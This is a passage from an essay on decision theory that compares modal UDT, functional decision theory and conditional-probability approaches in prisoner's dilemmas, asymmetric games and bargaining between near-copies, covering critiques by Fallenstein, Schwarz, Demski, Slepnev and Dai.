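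The agent's proofs give no sign of a mistake. Fallenstein compares this case with a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. In that problem, PA cannot prove what either action leads to, so the agent falls back on its default, and nobody should expect it to do well. In the problem with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, and the agent correctly picks the action with the better proven outcome.

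The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma when the cooperate-first agent meets the mirror that first checks PA's consistency. The agent cooperates only at level 0, where the implicit chicken rule applies and the mirror defects, so PA proves that cooperating yields 0. The chicken rule does contribute to this failure after all, because it determines the only level at which the agent cooperates.

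Against an exact copy, the agent's evidence about the action it doesn't take is just as odd. The cooperate-first agent defects only at level 1, where PA seems to prove that it cooperates. But the copy defects there too, so the agent correctly concludes that defecting yields a payoff of 1. Such impossible cases do no harm as long as the opponent's move depends on the agent's in the same way as in the real case.

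Fallenstein's diagnosis explains less about FairBot and near-copies. Against the mirror, the cooperate-first agent reaches a wrong conclusion about what would happen if it acted otherwise. Against FairBot or a near-copy with the other search order, it proves no outcome for either action, so it reaches no such conclusion.

### Intervening on a decision procedure

If provable implication gives poor answers, we can instead suppose directly that the agent's decision procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in functional decision theory (FDT). They draw a graph of which facts depend on which, change the procedure's output, and trace the effects on everything that depends on it.

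This change is hard to interpret. A procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing it to be different is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to understand that supposition. Addition might have a single exception, the symbol "1,048" might name a different number, or the two sides of the equation might use different bases. Each reading changes different facts elsewhere. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that in ordinary mathematics a false supposition implies everything, so FDT would imply that two-boxing leads to an empty box, a full box and a box with a round square in it.

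*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tentatively suggests discarding every supposition from which everything follows. Only the action that FDT recommends would then remain. This removes the contradictions, but also the alternatives the agent was supposed to compare that action with. Modal UDT's chicken rule handles Schwarz's objection better. The cooperate-first agent's move is undecidable in PA, so neither possible move implies everything there.

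A second difficulty arises when the two players have different roles. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between a guard and an inmate who are copies of each other.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Each copy learns its role before it moves. In its published form, FDT changes the procedure's output for the role the agent has observed and leaves the output for the other role unchanged. Defection then looks better to both copies, so the inmate gets −1 and the other copy gets 0. An agent that chose a move for each role in advance would cooperate in both. As a commenter points out, Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which avoids the problem.

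Modal UDT cooperates here without choosing for both roles, because each role ranks the four outcomes in the usual order. The players get payoffs of 3 and 4. Löb's theorem connects their moves, a link the graph leaves out.

### Replacing proof with conditional probability

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that changing a procedure's output is the wrong method for near-copies in general. Real agents have limited computing power, so they can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably use different shortcuts and different amounts of computation. In the graph, the ideal theory influences both approximations, but neither approximation influences the other. Changing one agent's output therefore doesn't change the other player's move, and defection gains a point as usual.

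The post's alternative is to ask how likely each outcome is given that the agent's procedure has a certain output. Cooperating is then evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperation, and therefore that the other player will cooperate too. Suppose the agent initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either move, and each player independently follows the recommendation with probability 0.9. Their moves match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With the payoffs used here, the agent's expected payoff is 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 given cooperation and 0.82 + 3 × 0.18 = 1.36 given defection, so it cooperates. It would defect if each player's probability of following the recommendation were below about 0.85.

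An agent that intervenes on its own output could reply that the other player might be using exactly the same approximation. With these payoffs, that reply works only if the probability of an exact match is above one half. According to the post, this is far too much to expect, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the connection between the players.

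The post considers several other ways to rescue intervention:

- **Exact solutions to easy problems.** Both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases such as the prisoner's dilemma. The post replies that they would have to agree on which cases count as simple, since a difference over even one case would give them different procedures.
- **A natural way to approximate.** Agents might converge on similar shortcuts. The post answers that this would make their moves more strongly correlated, which helps an agent that uses conditional probability more than one that needs an exact match.
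- **Imagining oneself as the ideal agent.** Each approximator could act as though its choice were the ideal theory's, and so as though it influenced the other player. But an ideal agent facing such an approximator would expect it to cooperate, and would defect. If both players reason this way, both defect.

The only commenter on the post objects that it takes the rules for drawing these graphs too seriously. In the commenter's view, people add a node for a procedure because it gives them a practical model of a decision's consequences, and different agents may reasonably draw different models. Modal UDT's behaviour supports part of this reply. A cooperate-first agent cooperates with a version with a different default, although the two disagree in other games, so agreement in every case is too strict a condition. But the failure between the two search orders is just the kind of fragility that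 the post describes.

Conditional probability also has limits. The post says it has no firm account of what correlation between mathematical facts means, and that agents developed separately from simple principles might be only weakly correlated, in which case conditioning wouldn't produce cooperation either. Similar code doesn't guarantee a correlation. In the first four levels of the match between the two search orders, the opponent cooperates in one of the two levels where the agent cooperates and in one of the two where the agent defects. An agent that treated these levels as equally likely would learn nothing about its opponent from its own move, so it would defect.

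The proposal also does little to secure FairBot's cooperation. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the agent cooperates, however confident the agent is that its own cooperation is correlated with FairBot's. The agent must therefore reach its decision in a way that PA can verify.

### Two agents that both try to move first

Abram Demski argues that updateless decision theory has trouble with other agents under any formalism. An updateless agent fixes its policy before taking in information, including information about the other player. This is an advantage against an opponent that responds to what it learns, because the opponent has to adapt. But when two updateless agents meet, each wants to fix its policy first while also understanding how the other will respond. Demski compares this to people trying to coordinate by each writing a decision on a slip of paper, without being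 allowed to look at anyone else's.

Choosing a policy in advance works for a single agent because all its future selves can start from the same beliefs. Two separate agents have no shared starting point, so each may choose a policy that would have worked well only with a different partner. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, since a game may have several Nash equilibria and the players need some way to arrive at the same one.

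Dai illustrates the problem with a bargaining game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets its number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. Every pair of numbers that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. In Dai's story, a human who doesn't know how an updateless agent works, but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, but it would have done better if it had been unable to predict the human.

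Modal UDT also writes 1 against a program that always writes 9. Against an exact copy it writes 5, because PA proves that both write the same number, and 5 is then the highest payoff that any choice provably gets. This symmetry determines which equilibrium exact copies reach. PA doesn't prove the symmetry for near-copies, and updateless decision theory has no other way to select an equilibrium.

Demski thinks that agents normally solve this problem by learning about each other over repeated play, real or imagined, and sees something similar even in modal agents. The levels resemble rounds of a repeated game, and a box resembles a summary of its history. On this reading, FairBot plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. Demski offers the comparison only as an intuition, but it fits the matches described here. The two search orders produce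 different first moves, and since a false box never becomes true again, no later level can undo the harm.

However, learning doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A set of results known as the folk theorem shows that repeated games have very many equilibria, some of them bad for everyone. Learning would therefore replace the problem of reaching an agreement with the problem of avoiding bad equilibria.

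Slepnev replied to Demski that games with several players have no best player, since the best choice depends on who else is playing. Slepnev thought that updateless decision theory solves part of the problem and that researchers should try to extend that part. Demski agreed that no player is best against everyone, but wanted an account of games that follows from a general theory of decisions, without special rules for reasoning about other agents.

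The disagreement is unresolved. In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a commenter cites a list of open problems for updateless decision theory that Slepnev had published 13 years earlier, and considers the general case of agents that know each other's source code still open. A reply describes early results from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot assign a single probability to every possibility. In repeated games, these agents seem to reach outcomes that give each player more than it could guarantee alone, and that leave little room to make one player better off without harming another. The reply says this work is not yet written up. The results also concern repeated games, whereas two near-copies in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma have no earlier rounds to learn from.
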